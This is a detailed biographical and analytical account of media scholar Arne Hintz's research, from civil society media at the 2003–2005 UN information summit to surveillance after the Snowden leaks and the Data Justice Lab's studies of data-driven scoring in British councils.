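# Arne Hintz: career and work, from civil society media research to the Data Justice Lab

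## Doctoral research on civil society media at a United Nations summit

Arne Hintz is a political scientist and media scholar at Cardiff University in Wales. He studies how citizens make their own media and try to influence media policy and, in his later work, what say they have over how governments use data about them. In 2017 he founded the Data Justice Lab, a research group at Cardiff, with Lina Dencik and Joanna Redden. Data justice is the study of datafication from the standpoint of social justice, including its unequal effects on different groups. Datafication means turning people's lives and behaviour into data that institutions analyse and act on.

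Hintz earned a master's degree in International Political Economy at Warwick University in 1999 and a doctorate in Political Science at the University of Hamburg in 2008. According to his Cardiff University staff profile, *Dr Arne Hintz*, he was program director of a media research centre at Central European University in Budapest from 2007 to 2009 and a research fellow at McGill University in Montreal from 2009 to 2012. He then became a lecturer at Cardiff, where he was promoted to senior lecturer in 2015 and reader in 2019.

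He also has experience in newspaper and online journalism and in public relations. As a volunteer, he worked with community radio stations and helped set up online projects such as Indymedia, a worldwide network of websites where activists publish their own news. For his doctorate, he followed people involved in this kind of media at a United Nations summit to find out whether they could change anything there.

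### The summit and its rules

The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) was the first UN summit to deal only with information and communication. It met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency concerned mainly with technology and infrastructure, organised the summit. The UN invited business and civil society to take an active part alongside governments, an approach called multi-stakeholder governance.

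Hadl and Hintz (2005), in *Civil Society Media at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS)*, describe four recognised kinds of participant (governments, the private sector, UN bodies and civil society), each with its own accreditation and scope for participation. Civil society groups formed caucuses and working groups, which wrote proposals, lobbied delegations and nominated speakers. But only the member states could adopt the two official texts, a Declaration of Principles and a Plan of Action. China, Russia and Pakistan tried to limit civil society to observer status or less, and registration requirements and lack of money had already kept many groups out.

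The texts went through drafts over almost two years, with disputed wording in square brackets. As late as 1 December 2003, ITU's *Non-Paper of the facilitation team on the Draft Plan of Action* (2003) had brackets around a sentence recognising the essential role of the media. According to WSIS's (2003) report on the last preparatory session, a working group under a Swiss state secretary, Marc Furrer, was still negotiating both texts on 6 December, four days before the opening. By then the civil society groups had largely stopped contributing. They had withdrawn their support two months before the summit and wrote their own declaration, WSIS Civil Society's *Shaping Information Societies for Human Needs* (2003).

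Scholars disagree about how new civil society's role at the summit was. *The Impact of Participation*, a working paper from a research centre in Bremen, calls the involvement of civil society in the drafting innovative. In *Civil Society Media at the WSIS*, Hintz (2006) found the reality "rather conservative", because governments often shut civil society out of the negotiations themselves.

### Three spaces in Geneva

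Hintz wrote a 2005 paper with Gabriele Hadl, then a doctoral candidate at Ritsumeikan University in Kyoto. Each had done three years of fieldwork at the summit, its preparatory conferences and related meetings. The paper covers only the Geneva phase and is about media that neither companies nor states run, and why they achieved so little there.

These media came from three traditions. Community media, especially local radio, belong to the people they serve and involve them in making programmes. Alternative media define themselves by content that challenges the mainstream and by working without hierarchy. Tactical media are short-lived interventions by individuals or small groups, such as altered billboards and mock websites. Hadl and Hintz looked at three spaces where people from these traditions were active and found a different problem in each.

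The Media Caucus was the main civil society body for broadcasting and the press, but commercial broadcasters' unions had founded it. Newspaper associations, public broadcasters, press freedom organisations and the World Association of Community Radio Broadcasters (AMARC) joined them. The caucus defended freedom of expression but said little definite about concentrated ownership. One member, the International Association of Broadcasting, treated regulation of ownership and content as a threat to free expression and blocked concrete proposals to support community media. AMARC still went along with the caucus because some governments were trying to weaken the human rights language and it needed allies. Hintz added in 2006 that commercial media were in effect represented twice at the summit, because firms such as Time-Warner and Sony also belonged to the International Chamber of Commerce, which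 led the business delegation.

AMARC and others therefore set up the Community Media Working Group. Hadl and Hintz thought its focus was too narrow. It concentrated on local radio and poverty relief, said less about print and the web, and seldom criticised the commercial media its members were working with in the caucus. Indymedia, the American satellite network Deep Dish and the Korean media centre MediACT put most of their efforts elsewhere. At the Community Media Forum, a side event the working group helped organise, such groups got the last session, little speaking time and no interpreters. Hintz viewed the working group more favourably in his 2006 chapter, where he argued that poverty and access offered the best chance of a result because they were already concerns of the summit.

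Other activists refused to take part in the summit. A loose network of hackers, free software developers and Indymedia groups ran WSIS? WE SEIZE!, a series of events in the centre of Geneva with a conference, a media laboratory and street protests. They discussed topics the official agenda left out, including surveillance, information warfare and the ownership of ideas through copyright. Its weakness was a lack of contact with sympathisers inside the summit. Community radio activists streamed audio from the summit building while WSIS? WE SEIZE! streamed video from the city, but nobody connected the two streams.

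### A definition of civil society media

Hadl and Hintz attribute all three problems partly to muddled concepts. Civil society groups had treated "the media", including corporations, as one sector, and then used "community media" to mean everything non-commercial. Hadl and Hintz propose the umbrella term "civil society media", which they define as media "by and for civil society, with civic means and goals". "Media" here covers texts, technologies and organisations.

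The definition covers a media project's organisation, audience, content and purpose. Part of civil society should own or control the project, and people should take part in it and make decisions collectively. The audience should be members of civil society, especially under-represented groups, who also help to produce the content. The content should be critical of the mainstream and open to dialogue. The purpose should be social benefit, empowerment and more democratic communication.

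A project only has to meet most of the criteria. MediACT qualifies despite public funding and an internal hierarchy, because its purpose, audience and content fit. FM Waiwai, a radio station in Kobe, also qualifies. It is legally a business, but non-professionals run it and it responds to minorities. A newspaper with dissenting content does not qualify if a corporation owns it for profit and readers have no part in it. Right-wing radical media and Stalinist propaganda do not qualify either, on the grounds that they aim to destroy or take over civil society.

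This test works for clear cases but less well for hard ones, because Hadl and Hintz do not weight the criteria and leave the judgement to be made case by case. That matters because they wanted a future "Civil Society Media Caucus" to be able to use the term to turn away media that did not fit, and they do not say who would decide.

### The demand for a community media fund

The response to AMARC's demand for the inclusion of community media shows how much a better concept could have achieved. On 2 June 2003, AMARC (2003) complained that community media were missing from both drafts. It submitted amendments and asked for a fair share of radio frequencies and licences, as well as public financial and technological support. By 22 August, the draft Plan of Action gave community media, along with public service broadcasting, "specific and crucial roles" in the information society. It also called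 on governments to "give recognition and support to media based in local communities".

The working group wanted firmer commitments. Steve Buckley, a leading figure in AMARC, circulated the group's text for endorsement on 12 September (Buckley 2003, *Community Media statement*). The group proposed a Community Media Fund, to be in place by 2006 under a partnership of donors and civil society organisations. The fund would pay for new community radio and for community media content, with provision for the poorest communities and for the equal participation of women and girls. Governments were already discussing a general fund for information technology, but the group expected private providers and some donors to steer such money into telecommunications networks. The group pointed out that nearly a third of the world's population had no reliable electricity, while radio could reach 90 per cent.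 It also asked for licensing rules that would allow a community broadcaster in every community by 2010.

The media section of the *Plan of Action*, which governments adopted at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) on 12 December 2003, does not mention community media. The one remaining phrase is under cultural diversity, in paragraph 23(j): "Give support to media based in local communities".

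Hadl and Hintz correctly present this phrase as what survived when governments deleted the other references. But it is not a watered-down version of the fund, which does not appear in the text at all. A slightly stronger version of the phrase had been in the draft since August, three weeks before the working group published its proposal. Negotiators removed the words "recognition and", then tied the support to local languages, heritage and remote populations.

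According to Hadl and Hintz, a group of governments with strong ties to national media corporations, led by El Salvador, opposed any mention of community media as well as limits on media concentration. At the summit, people disagreed publicly about whether there had been any opposition. In AFP's *Community radio seizes the airwaves at information summit* (2003), the conference spokeswoman, Francine Lambert, said that no delegation had proposed anything on community media for the declaration. Buckley called this "complete nonsense". He told the agency that delegations had proposed amendments and later lost them, and he blamed El Salvador and Mexico in particular. The August draft shows that community media was under discussion, but it does not settle the dispute, since it belonged to the Plan of Action and Lambert was talking about the declaration.

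Buckley was campaigning for the proposal, so his word alone would be weak evidence, but Hintz also interviewed Wolf Ludwig, who took notes in the governments' negotiating group on media. El Salvador did the same again in the second phase. Olinca Marino, writing for APC, a network of civil society internet organisations, reported in 2005 that the Salvadoran delegation had strongly rejected the term "community radios" when Argentina proposed it with Brazil's support. The motive is much less certain. Marino reports the link between El Salvador's government and the broadcasters' association as a rumour, and Hadl and Hintz offer no evidence for the "strong ties".

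In February 2005 the working group asked for a smaller measure, a Community Radio Fund for Africa (Buckley 2005, *CS intervention-community media fund*). After Tunis, Hintz concluded that the summit had ignored the fund, along with the proposals on frequencies and national legislation. A clearer definition of civil society media might have kept commercial broadcasters out of the Media Caucus, but it could not have excluded El Salvador from the negotiations. Hadl and Hintz partly concede this when they write that the activists had little control over most of the obstacles they met.

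### The 2009 book

*Civil Society Media and Global Governance* (Hintz, 2009) is a 320-page study of the same case. Hintz asks how activists and advocates for community, alternative and citizens' media deal with global media policy, whether anyone recognises their concerns, and whether multi-stakeholder governance has a place for them. He examines their agendas and strategies at WSIS, follows their successes and failures, and proposes a new conceptual framework for relations between such media and global policy. The book is very probably his doctoral thesis, because the 2005 paper describes the WSIS research as part of his doctoral project and the book came out a year after the degree. However, neither the publisher, LIT Verlag, nor Cardiff University calls it his thesis.

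Hintz makes the argument most clearly in his 2006 chapter, which covers both phases of the summit. He begins with the loss of legitimacy that occurs as more decisions move to international bodies and national parliaments control fewer of them. Civil society participation is supposed to make up for some of this loss. In practice, multi-stakeholder forums mostly admit large, professional organisations. Grassroots groups without legal status, money or a hierarchy stay outside, some because they have no choice and others because they think taking part would legitimise an illegitimate process. This split hurts both sides, since research on social movements finds that campaigns succeed when their members are densely connected and share a sense of identity.

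WSIS hardly met these conditions, and most governments and businesses were indifferent or hostile. Hintz counts only two small gains in the official texts, the commitments to freedom of expression and to media diversity. He recommends that those inside negotiate over wording while those outside develop more radical proposals, add technical knowledge and organise public pressure. He also wants multi-stakeholder forums to change so that less organised groups can use them.

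Hintz is more hopeful about indirect effects, though he calls them elusive. He thinks the many side events that celebrated grassroots media shaped the agenda for later debates. They may have, but full side events are evidence of interest during the summit, not of influence on later policy.

### Activist and researcher

In the 2006 chapter, Hintz describes himself as "an active participant" in the summit from 2002 to 2005, including in the spaces he analyses. He combined what he observed with interviews and an analysis of summit documents and mailing lists. Taking part gave him material that an outsider would have struggled to get, because many of the working group's statements never entered a public archive. He could also report firsthand that, during the Tunis phase, Tunisian delegates came to the working group's meetings in large numbers and kept interrupting, which made it hard to discuss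 strategy at all.

Hintz's account risks being partial because he had helped to build Indymedia, and Indymedia activists were among the organisers of WSIS? WE SEIZE!. Buckley was also both a main actor in the story and one of its sources. But Hintz does criticise his own side at length. He faults the working group for its narrow agenda, and the activists outside for their poor organisation and for seeing no value in following the summit at all.

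He returned to the problem with Stefania Milan, a sociologist of media activism and a frequent co-author. In *Social Science is Police Science*, Hintz and Milan (2010) write as "former media activists". They draw on separate research between 2006 and 2009 on grassroots tech groups, small volunteer collectives that run e-mail, web hosting and encryption tools for other activists. The title comes from an interviewee whose group had refused all surveys because social science was "too often a police science". Published details of a group's size, methods and alliances can help those who want to shut it down. Activists also complained that researchers build careers on work that activists do unpaid in their free time, and that interviews single out individuals in groups that act collectively.

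The practical advice is that researchers should expect weeks or months of correspondence before the first interview, and should use encrypted e-mail if the group does. They can send one question a week, so that the group can discuss it at its meeting and answer together. They should choose questions that matter to the activists and set aside some time or funding for them. An account of how groups connect can do harm even if the researchers change the names.

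Nearly all of this protects activists from researchers. Hintz and Milan do recommend critical self-reflection and a mix of methods, but they say little about the opposite danger, that a researcher who needs a group's trust will avoid questions it dislikes. They also object that academics gain the power to define the activism they study while the activists remain obscure, a criticism that fits Hintz's earlier work. Five years before, he and Hadl had drawn up a definition that would determine which media could join a civil society caucus, and it included activists who had refused to take part in the summit.

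## Media policy and surveillance research in Budapest, Montreal and Cardiff

Hintz moved to Budapest in 2007 and received his doctorate in 2008, although the career summary on his Cardiff University profile puts the doctorate before the move. In Budapest he was Program Director of the Center for Media and Communication Studies. He then spent three years in Montreal before joining Cardiff in October 2012. Over these years his research shifted from activist media to internet regulation, and then to surveillance.

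In Montreal he managed Mapping Global Media Policy, an international research project that ran from 2009 to 2012. In a 2010 paper setting out the project's concepts, Marc Raboy and Claudia Padovani argued that authority over media policy lies at several overlapping levels, from the local to the global. Hintz kept this approach in his later work. *Enabling Digital Citizenship?* (Hintz and Brown, 2017) traces the British rules on storing phone and internet records across these levels. A 2006 European Union directive required every member state to have such rules. After the EU's Court of Justice struck it down in 2014, Britain passed its own act to keep the main provisions. Two members of parliament then persuaded the High Court to declare part of that act unlawful.

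### Groups that refused to take part

In Budapest, Hintz and Stefania Milan also studied activists who wanted no part in policy-making at any level. For *At the margins of Internet governance* (Hintz and Milan, 2009), they interviewed members of eight European grassroots tech groups, which run online services for other activists. A typical group has about half a dozen members. Nadir, a German collective, once turned a barn into a media centre from which thousands of environmental activists could report on a protest against nuclear waste shipments.

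Hintz and Milan e-mailed their questions over several weeks around the 2007 meeting of the Internet Governance Forum, which came out of WSIS. The forum cannot take binding decisions, but it was more open to civil society than the summit had been. The tech groups still stayed away. A third of the interviewees asked to encrypt their answers. Some replied as individuals, and others only after their group had discussed the questions.

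Most of the activists said they would refuse an invitation to take part in policy-making. They expected companies and governments to take the real decisions elsewhere and include activists only for show. They also had little time, and one interviewee would rather set up a public internet access point at a protest camp than debate governance. The groups also decide by consensus and reject representatives, so they cannot send a delegate with authority to negotiate, and they are too slow to respond to a draft that changes overnight. Hintz and Milan conclude that travel money and easier registration, the remedies proposed at WSIS, would not be enough. They want a more decentralised system in which the people affected by a rule help to make it.

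Hintz and Milan are less clear about how such a system would restrain a large company or a government. The interviewees distrusted regulation but made exceptions for privacy and for measures against monopolies, which only states can enforce. Data retention laws had already forced the groups to either hand over information about their users or pay for a court case. Hintz and Milan do note that the activists' faith in self-regulation resembles what the private sector wants and ignores how unevenly technical knowledge is spread.

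### Policy hacking and WikiLeaks

Hintz identified a middle way between petitioning officials and avoiding them, which he calls policy hacking. Citizens draft or assemble law and policy proposals themselves, whereas lobbyists would leave the drafting to officials. The term appears in the titles of three of his book chapters between 2013 and 2019.

The Icelandic Modern Media Initiative is the best-known case. After Iceland's banks collapsed in 2008, activists and members of parliament, with help from the publishers of WikiLeaks, searched other countries' laws for the strongest protections for journalists' sources, whistleblowers and publishers, and combined them into one package. In June 2010 the Icelandic parliament adopted a resolution asking the government to turn the package into law. The ministries still had to write the bills, which took years.

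Policy hacking is close to lobbying. AMARC, the community radio association, had also written its own amendments at WSIS, but to a text that governments had started and could finish without it. The Icelandic activists instead began with a programme of their own.

WikiLeaks, a website for leaked documents, was also the starting point for *Beyond WikiLeaks* (2013), which Hintz edited with Benedetta Brevini and Patrick McCurdy. When the site published American diplomatic cables in late 2010, Amazon stopped hosting it, and PayPal, Visa and Mastercard stopped handling its donations, all without a court order. Private companies could evidently restrict a publisher as effectively as a state could, and much of what Hintz wrote next was about this kind of power. His Cardiff University publication list includes articles on "digital gatekeepers" (2012), the outsourcing of surveillance to companies (2014)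 and censorship by social media platforms (2015). In *The politics of surveillance policy*, Hintz and Dencik (2016) treat a platform's terms of service as a form of policy because these terms set the limits of free speech and privacy for its users.

### The project on the Snowden leaks

In June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency. The documents showed that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were collecting ordinary people's communications in bulk. Hintz led Digital Citizenship and Surveillance Society, a British research project on the consequences, which ran from October 2014 to July 2016 with public funding from the Economic and Social Research Council. Schapals (2016), in *Whistleblowers and journalists in the digital age*, lists the other investigators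 as Dencik and Karin Wahl-Jorgensen at Cardiff, Ian Brown at Oxford and Michael Rogers at Delft University of Technology.

The project had four parts, on policy, technology, news media and civil society. The team interviewed 50 experts, ran focus groups, and analysed policy documents and press coverage. Hintz deposited interview and focus group transcripts and the press data with the UK Data Archive (*Digital citizenship and surveillance society*, 2017), so other researchers can check the conclusions against them.

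Hintz worked on policy with Brown, and between August 2015 and February 2016 they interviewed 13 people about the Investigatory Powers Bill, which was to bring Britain's scattered surveillance laws together in one statute. Three interviewees each came from politics, the security sector, industry and campaign groups, and one came from an oversight body. Most thought surveillance begins when someone collects a person's data, but the security interviewees and a few others thought it begins when an official examines the data or picks a target. On that second view, much of the bulk collection that Snowden revealed is intelligence gathering rather than surveillance.

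They all valued strong encryption, and none objected in principle to the police hacking a particular suspect's device under proper controls. Most of them worried about bulk hacking, which the bill allowed.

Hintz and Brown found that influence over the bill depended on access to the Home Office, the domestic security ministry that ran the process. The intelligence and police agencies had the closest access. A retired intelligence official told them that the National Crime Agency had suggested keeping data for one year, and this period stayed in the bill despite heavy criticism. The government consulted technology companies early, but the companies felt ignored. Campaign groups made many submissions but hardly changed the text. The bill became law in November 2016. Hintz and Brown welcome its openness about powers that the agencies had used in secret, but conclude that it kept those powers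 and in some cases extended them.

The problem resembles the one in Geneva, where civil society could comment but governments wrote the text. British officials, however, had begun to treat campaigners as useful partners, which had a drawback. One campaigner told Hintz and Brown that some colleagues were starting to accept bulk collection as a premise and argue only about the details.

Hintz again had ties to one side of the debate. A profile from the years of the project, Internet Policy Review's *Arne Hintz*, mentions that he had advised the Open Rights Group, which took the British government to the European Court of Human Rights over surveillance. The research article does cover the security side fairly, including one intelligence expert's view that Snowden's leaks only sped up a reform that would have happened anyway.

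In their 2016 article, Hintz and Dencik name eight forces that shaped the bill: the make-up of the government, policy norms, court rulings, civil society advocacy, technical development, companies, media coverage and public opinion. Court rulings and official reviews made a new law necessary, while security arguments and a quiet public helped make it permissive. Hintz and Dencik do not rank these forces, and a single case would hardly be enough to do so, but their chronology suggests that the election of May 2015 mattered a great deal. The Liberal Democrats had blocked an earlier surveillance bill while in coalition with the Conservatives, and Conservative ministers announced its return on the morning they won a majority.

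Rogers worked on the technical part with Grace Eden. They documented how the NSA had manipulated internet standards to make networks easier to monitor, and how the bodies that set those standards responded.

### What the press printed and what people knew

Wahl-Jorgensen led the work on news. In *The Normalization of Surveillance and the Invisibility of Digital Citizenship*, Wahl-Jorgensen, Bennett and Taylor (2017) coded 538 newspaper stories and 249 blog stories about five events, from the first leaks to the attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in January 2015. They argue that newspapers normalised surveillance by stressing national security and writing more about spying on politicians than on the public. Blogs were more critical and covered civil rights more, but had far fewer readers.

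The figures in *Surveillance normalization and critique* (Wahl-Jorgensen, Bennett and Cable, 2017) support the claim of normalization less firmly than the title suggests. In the newspaper stories, 9 per cent of opinions accepted surveillance or called for more of it, about two percentage points more than the 7.1 per cent that were critical. Another 6.1 per cent complained that the leaks had damaged the intelligence services, and the same share called for those services to be more accountable. There was a larger shift in who was mentioned as a target of surveillance. In coverage of the first leaks, 56.7 per cent of references to targets were to members of the public, but political elites later overtook them. One of the five events studied was the spying on embassies and world leaders, so the choice of events must account for part of this shift.

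The 11 journalists interviewed for the same study were often critical of mass surveillance themselves. Wahl-Jorgensen and her co-authors attribute the gap between these views and the coverage to reporting routines, since politicians were by far the most common sources and reporters are supposed to keep their own opinions out of the story.

For the civil society part, Dencik and Cable held ten focus groups with 52 people in 2015 and published the results in *The Advent of Surveillance Realism* (2017). They recruited students, pensioners, people on high and low incomes, and members of ethnic minorities, and told them beforehand only that the topic was digital media. Few participants knew what Snowden had leaked. Some confused him with Chelsea Manning, the soldier who had leaked documents to WikiLeaks, or with its founder, Julian Assange. Many felt uneasy about data collection but thought terrorism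 justified some of it. Hardly anyone used encryption. Young Muslims were more worried than most. One woman had been afraid to search for news about the Islamic State in case someone took her for a recruit.

Dencik and Cable call this state of mind "surveillance realism". They adapt the phrase from the critic Mark Fisher, who wrote that people cannot even imagine an alternative to capitalism. In the same way, people dislike surveillance but cannot picture a society without it, so their silence is resignation and should not count as consent.

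This reading fits the discussions well, but it comes from a small group. Although Cardiff University's *British citizens worry about their online presence amid state surveillance concerns* (2016) presented the result as true of the whole country, Dencik and Cable state that their groups are not statistically representative.

### Police use of social media

Dencik and Hintz also studied the police, with funding from American foundations. They published a report with Zoe Carey and Hina Pandya in 2015 on how British forces use social media to deal with "domestic extremism" and disorder, and an article with Carey in 2017 on the policing of protests. The police used software to search posts for signs of trouble before and during protests, and combined the results with other intelligence and their own professional judgement. Dencik, Hintz and Carey still saw dangers, because officers' biases could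 enter the analysis and some of the software had been built for marketing.

A security researcher whom Hintz and Brown interviewed held that an automated search for a specific target still depends on a human decision, but a campaigner they interviewed thought it more intrusive for a machine to assess who is a threat. In the police study, people and software made the assessment together, so human involvement alone is weak evidence that the result is fair.

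### From surveillance to data justice

The project's most important idea for Hintz's later work came from interviews with activists. Between March and June 2015, Dencik and Cable spoke to 11 people from organisations including Greenpeace, the Trades Union Congress, the Campaign Against Arms Trade and the Muslim Council of Wales. They left out digital rights groups because they wanted to know how other politically active people had responded to Snowden. Most of the interviewees had changed very little.

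The activists gave several reasons. Many had long assumed that the state was watching them, since British police have a history of infiltrating protest groups, and thought it could find out whatever it wanted. Some felt safe because their campaigns were legal and respectable. Others found that encryption conflicted with their principles. An activist from ACORN, a community organising group, had largely given it up, believing that an open and accessible approach achieves more than small groups using pressure tactics. Most had no time or money for new tools and thought that resisting surveillance required expert knowledge. They supported the digital rights groups and left the matter to them.

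Dencik, Hintz and Jonathan Cable took up this problem in *Towards Data Justice?* (2016). They argue that resistance to surveillance had become too narrow because it consisted mainly of encryption and legal campaigns for privacy, both of which need specialists. They propose treating the collection and use of data as a question of social justice, which would give a trade union or an anti-poverty campaign its own reason to care. Hintz and Dencik had already presented the idea in December 2015 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a gathering of hackers in Germany. The audience consisted largely of the specialists to whom the British activists had left the problem. According to the talk's abstract on Plex, the new framework was meant to be part of a wider agenda of social and economic justice that would appeal to a broader public.

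The evidence has a weakness because Dencik and Cable found most of the activists through existing contacts and chose people who were not responsible for their organisation's technical systems. The activists' technical colleagues may have been dealing with surveillance. That would still support the main point, since surveillance would be a job for technicians and not a concern of the campaign.

The proposal also depends on activists taking up data issues once someone presents them as matters of justice. The interviews could not test this assumption, but the Muslim activists' views give it some support, because they were more alert to surveillance than the others and already saw it as unequal treatment.

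### Digital citizenship

Hintz, Dencik and Wahl-Jorgensen brought the project's findings together in a book, *Digital Citizenship in a Datafied Society* (2018). They had set out its central argument in *Digital Citizenship and Surveillance Society* (2017), where they argued that digital citizenship covers both how people act as citizens through digital technology and how institutions treat them through it. Scholars usually define it only by what people do, such as campaigning online or reporting news themselves, and tend to celebrate it. Hintz, Dencik and Wahl-Jorgensen point out that people also leave data behind in almost everything they do, and that states and companies use these data to sort them into categories that affect how they are treated.

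One of their examples comes from the scholar John Cheney-Lippold. American law gives citizens more protection from the NSA than it gives foreigners, so the agency has to guess who is a citizen from phone numbers, languages and contacts. It treats a person as a foreigner if at least 51 per cent of the results suggest that they are one. An American citizen with many friends abroad can therefore lose this protection without finding out.

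Hintz and colleagues name four conditions for digital citizenship: secure infrastructure, laws that protect basic rights, adequate public knowledge, and informed use of digital tools. These should allow people to decide for themselves how they live with data. The conditions roughly match the project's four parts, and Britain did badly on all of them. The NSA had weakened technical standards, the new law confirmed the agencies' powers, newspapers said little about mass surveillance, and the public felt unable to act.

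Self-determination may not be the right goal. The NSA's guess about a person's nationality depends partly on what that person's friends do, and informed use will not change that. The focus groups also suggest that awareness does not lead to action, since even the participants who worried most about surveillance did not take up encryption. One reply is that infrastructure and law, which make up half of the authors' list, do not depend on the individual user. The book also has a chapter on collective resistance through protest, technology, policy and data activism, which covers the limits of that resistance and the prospects for a broader movement.

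### Offices and a return to global governance

Hintz has held at least two offices in the International Association for Media and Communication Research (IAMCR). According to Internet Policy Review, he chaired IAMCR's Community Communication Section while he was a senior lecturer. His later Cardiff University profile does not mention that office, but lists him as co-chair of the Global Media Policy Working Group in one place and as chair in another. It is uncertain whether he still holds this post, because the profile also describes a project that ended in 2020 as current.

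Hintz had studied the working group's subject in Montreal, and he returned to it with *Global Communication Governance at the Crossroads* (2023), a volume in a Palgrave and IAMCR book series. He edited it with Padovani, who had helped devise the concepts of the mapping project, and with Véronique Wavre, Gerard Goggin and Petros Iosifidis. The five also co-wrote the introduction.

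## The Data Justice Lab and its studies of British public services

The Data Justice Lab began in 2017 at Cardiff's School of Journalism, Media and Culture. Two of its founders, Hintz and Dencik, had worked on the project on the Snowden leaks and had proposed in 2016 to treat data as a question of social justice. Redden, the third founder, was working on the harms that big data can cause, such as discrimination. By July 2022 Emiliano Treré had joined them as a fourth co-director.

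Besides doing research, the lab ran workshops for journalists and public servants and produced a search tool and guidebooks. The Open Society Foundations, a grant-making network, funded the lab's two large studies of British public services. Dencik is the first author of *Data Scores as Governance* (2018), which she wrote with Hintz, Redden and Harry Warne, and Hintz is the first author of the study that followed.

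### The search for scoring systems

In 2018 there was no public record of which British authorities used data to rate the people they served. A House of Commons committee asked the government to publish a list that year, but a year later the government still had not done so. The lab tried to start a list of cases of what its members call citizen scoring, the use of data analytics in government to categorise, assess and predict individuals or populations. Just as a bank uses past transactions to produce a credit score and estimate whether a customer will repay a loan, a council can use school, police and housing records to estimate whether a child will come to harm.

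The team sent 423 freedom of information requests, mostly to councils. Of these, 20 were about particular systems and 403 were general. By the end of October 2018, 173 authorities had replied that they had no such systems and 59 that they held no information. Only 96 requests had produced any information, sometimes just the name of a common program. Of the 85 useful replies to the general request, three included an impact assessment. Some councils refused because the search would take more than the 18 staff hours the law allows, and others withheld documents to protect a supplier's commercial interests.

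After more replies had come in, *The 'golden view'* (Dencik, Redden and colleagues, 2019) listed 53 councils that used predictive analytics. The title comes from a manager in the London borough of Camden, who wanted a "golden view" of each citizen compiled from records across the council.

The true number of councils was probably higher. The most common entry on the list is risk-based verification, software that rates benefit claims for the risk of fraud or error. The requests identified 19 councils using it, but two of its suppliers advertised far more customers: Xantura more than 40 councils and Callcredit more than 70. Even if both exaggerated, many councils must have failed to mention it. However, the list is based on a loose definition of prediction. It includes Tableau, a general program for making charts, and software for routine health checks, so it is not a count of councils that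 scored individual residents.

### How Bristol scored its children

The team also studied six systems in detail and interviewed 17 people who built, managed or used them. Only some of the systems scored people. Kent pooled the health and care records of almost two million people, with names removed, to plan services. Camden matched records from different departments and used the results to look for fraud, such as the illegal subletting of council flats. Bristol made the most extensive use of data about children.

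Bristol's system grew out of Troubled Families, a national programme for households with problems such as unemployment, crime and truancy. The council combined 35 datasets on about 54,000 families, including records of school attendance, domestic abuse and arrests. It relied on its legal duties to justify this and did not ask the families for consent.

Staff then built a model to find children at risk of sexual exploitation. They profiled confirmed victims from the previous two or three years, and the model scored every young person in the database from 0 to 100 by how closely they resembled this group. Bristol City Council adds, in an undated account of the model, that staff first totalled known warning signs in police data, such as going missing, and combined the total with the prediction.

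A girl who had begun to miss school, and whose home the police had visited because of domestic abuse, would have had a higher score for both reasons. Having relatives who looked after her or a club she enjoyed would not have lowered it, because the model used only negative information. A worker who opened her record would have seen the score and a paragraph explaining it. If she already had a case coordinator, the council would have asked what that person was doing to protect her. If nobody was helping her, someone might have approached the family. High scores went to social work teams and lower ones to services such as youth work. The council wrote that it used the model to assign 243 cases to key workers in one year.

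Many of these families may have welcomed a key worker, but the council had not consulted them or measured whether early intervention worked. People also could not find out their own score in any of the six systems. The Bristol team did check the model's accuracy every week, using precision (the share of flagged children who are victims) and recall (the share of victims whom the model flags). One of its data scientists also worried about feedback loops, because a worker might alert the police about someone with a high score, and that contact with the police would then raise the score further.

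The managers stressed that professionals made the decisions. Dencik and colleagues doubted that this safeguard was enough, since overstretched staff may defer to a number. The same data scientist feared that workers would "forget all of their professional knowledge" once they saw a number.

### What became of the models

By June 2021 the model was flagging about 450 children, according to council figures in The Bristol Cable (2021), a local newspaper. Two years later the council stopped using it, along with a second model for criminal exploitation. The Bristol Cable's *Surveillance isn’t safeguarding* (2026) quotes the council's conclusion that the two models were "not fit for operational use".

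Wilding and Burgess's 2026 investigation for Liberty Investigates and WIRED, *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, gives the fullest account of what went wrong. Avon and Somerset Police, whose data scientist had built the models, wanted to use them across five council areas but could not get the other councils' data. The force therefore stopped using Bristol's data as well and ran the models on police records alone. Staff noticed that some recent victims of sexual offences now scored lower than burglars. The lab had studied the earlier versions of the models, so the later failure does not prove that the 2018 scores were wrong.

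In 2018 a council data scientist told the lab that Bristol had built its system in-house because nobody can explain a "black box" from outside. When Social Finance, a non-profit organisation, reviewed the project in 2023, it could not test the models because nobody could find the source code. The lab had seen private suppliers as an added obstacle to transparency, as they were in Hackney, but Bristol's experience suggests that public ownership does little for transparency if staff do not document their work.

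Gary Davies, who led the Bristol team, told Wilding and Burgess that his staff never relied on the scores, because they neither understood nor valued them. Most of the children with the highest scores already had a social worker. If he is right, the scores did little harm or good. His account is hard to reconcile with the council's earlier statement about the 243 cases.

Wilding and Burgess also quote the lab's remark that the variables in such models "can in practice be proxies for poverty" as a finding about Bristol, but in the 2018 study it comes from a passage on criticism of systems in other countries. The remark does fit Bristol's later model for criminal exploitation, which used rent arrears and free school meals.

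The London borough of Hackney bought its system from Xantura. When a child's risk passed a threshold, the system sent a report to a social worker. The council did not tell families that it was using their data, and it withheld the manuals to protect Xantura's business. According to promotional material, more than 80 per cent of the households that the model rated most at risk really were at risk. Dencik and colleagues object that the number of households flagged wrongly also matters. If accurate, the promotional figure implies that just under a fifth were, but it does not show how many children in danger the model missed. Hackney cancelled the pilot in late 2019, according to *Datafied child welfare services* (Redden, Dencik and Warne, 2020), an article that Hintz did not co-write.

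### Austerity

Central government had cut its funding for English councils by up to 60 per cent since 2010. The lab's members argue that these cuts drove the spread of scoring, because councils hoped to direct their remaining money to the people who needed it most. Their best evidence is that the people who built and ran the systems gave the same explanation. A developer at Avon and Somerset Police called data systems "a strategic imperative" for any organisation facing cuts.

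Austerity was not the only motive. Xantura's developers also referred to notorious cases such as the deaths of Victoria Climbié and Baby P, children whom agencies had failed to protect partly because they did not share what they knew. The lab did not compare councils that had deep cuts with those that had smaller ones, so it could not determine how much each motive mattered.

The cuts also limited what a score could achieve. One Bristol data scientist asked the council's ethics board what to do with a list of 100 people when staff could work with only ten. Some frontline workers wondered why they should look for more families in need when they could not cope with the ones they had.

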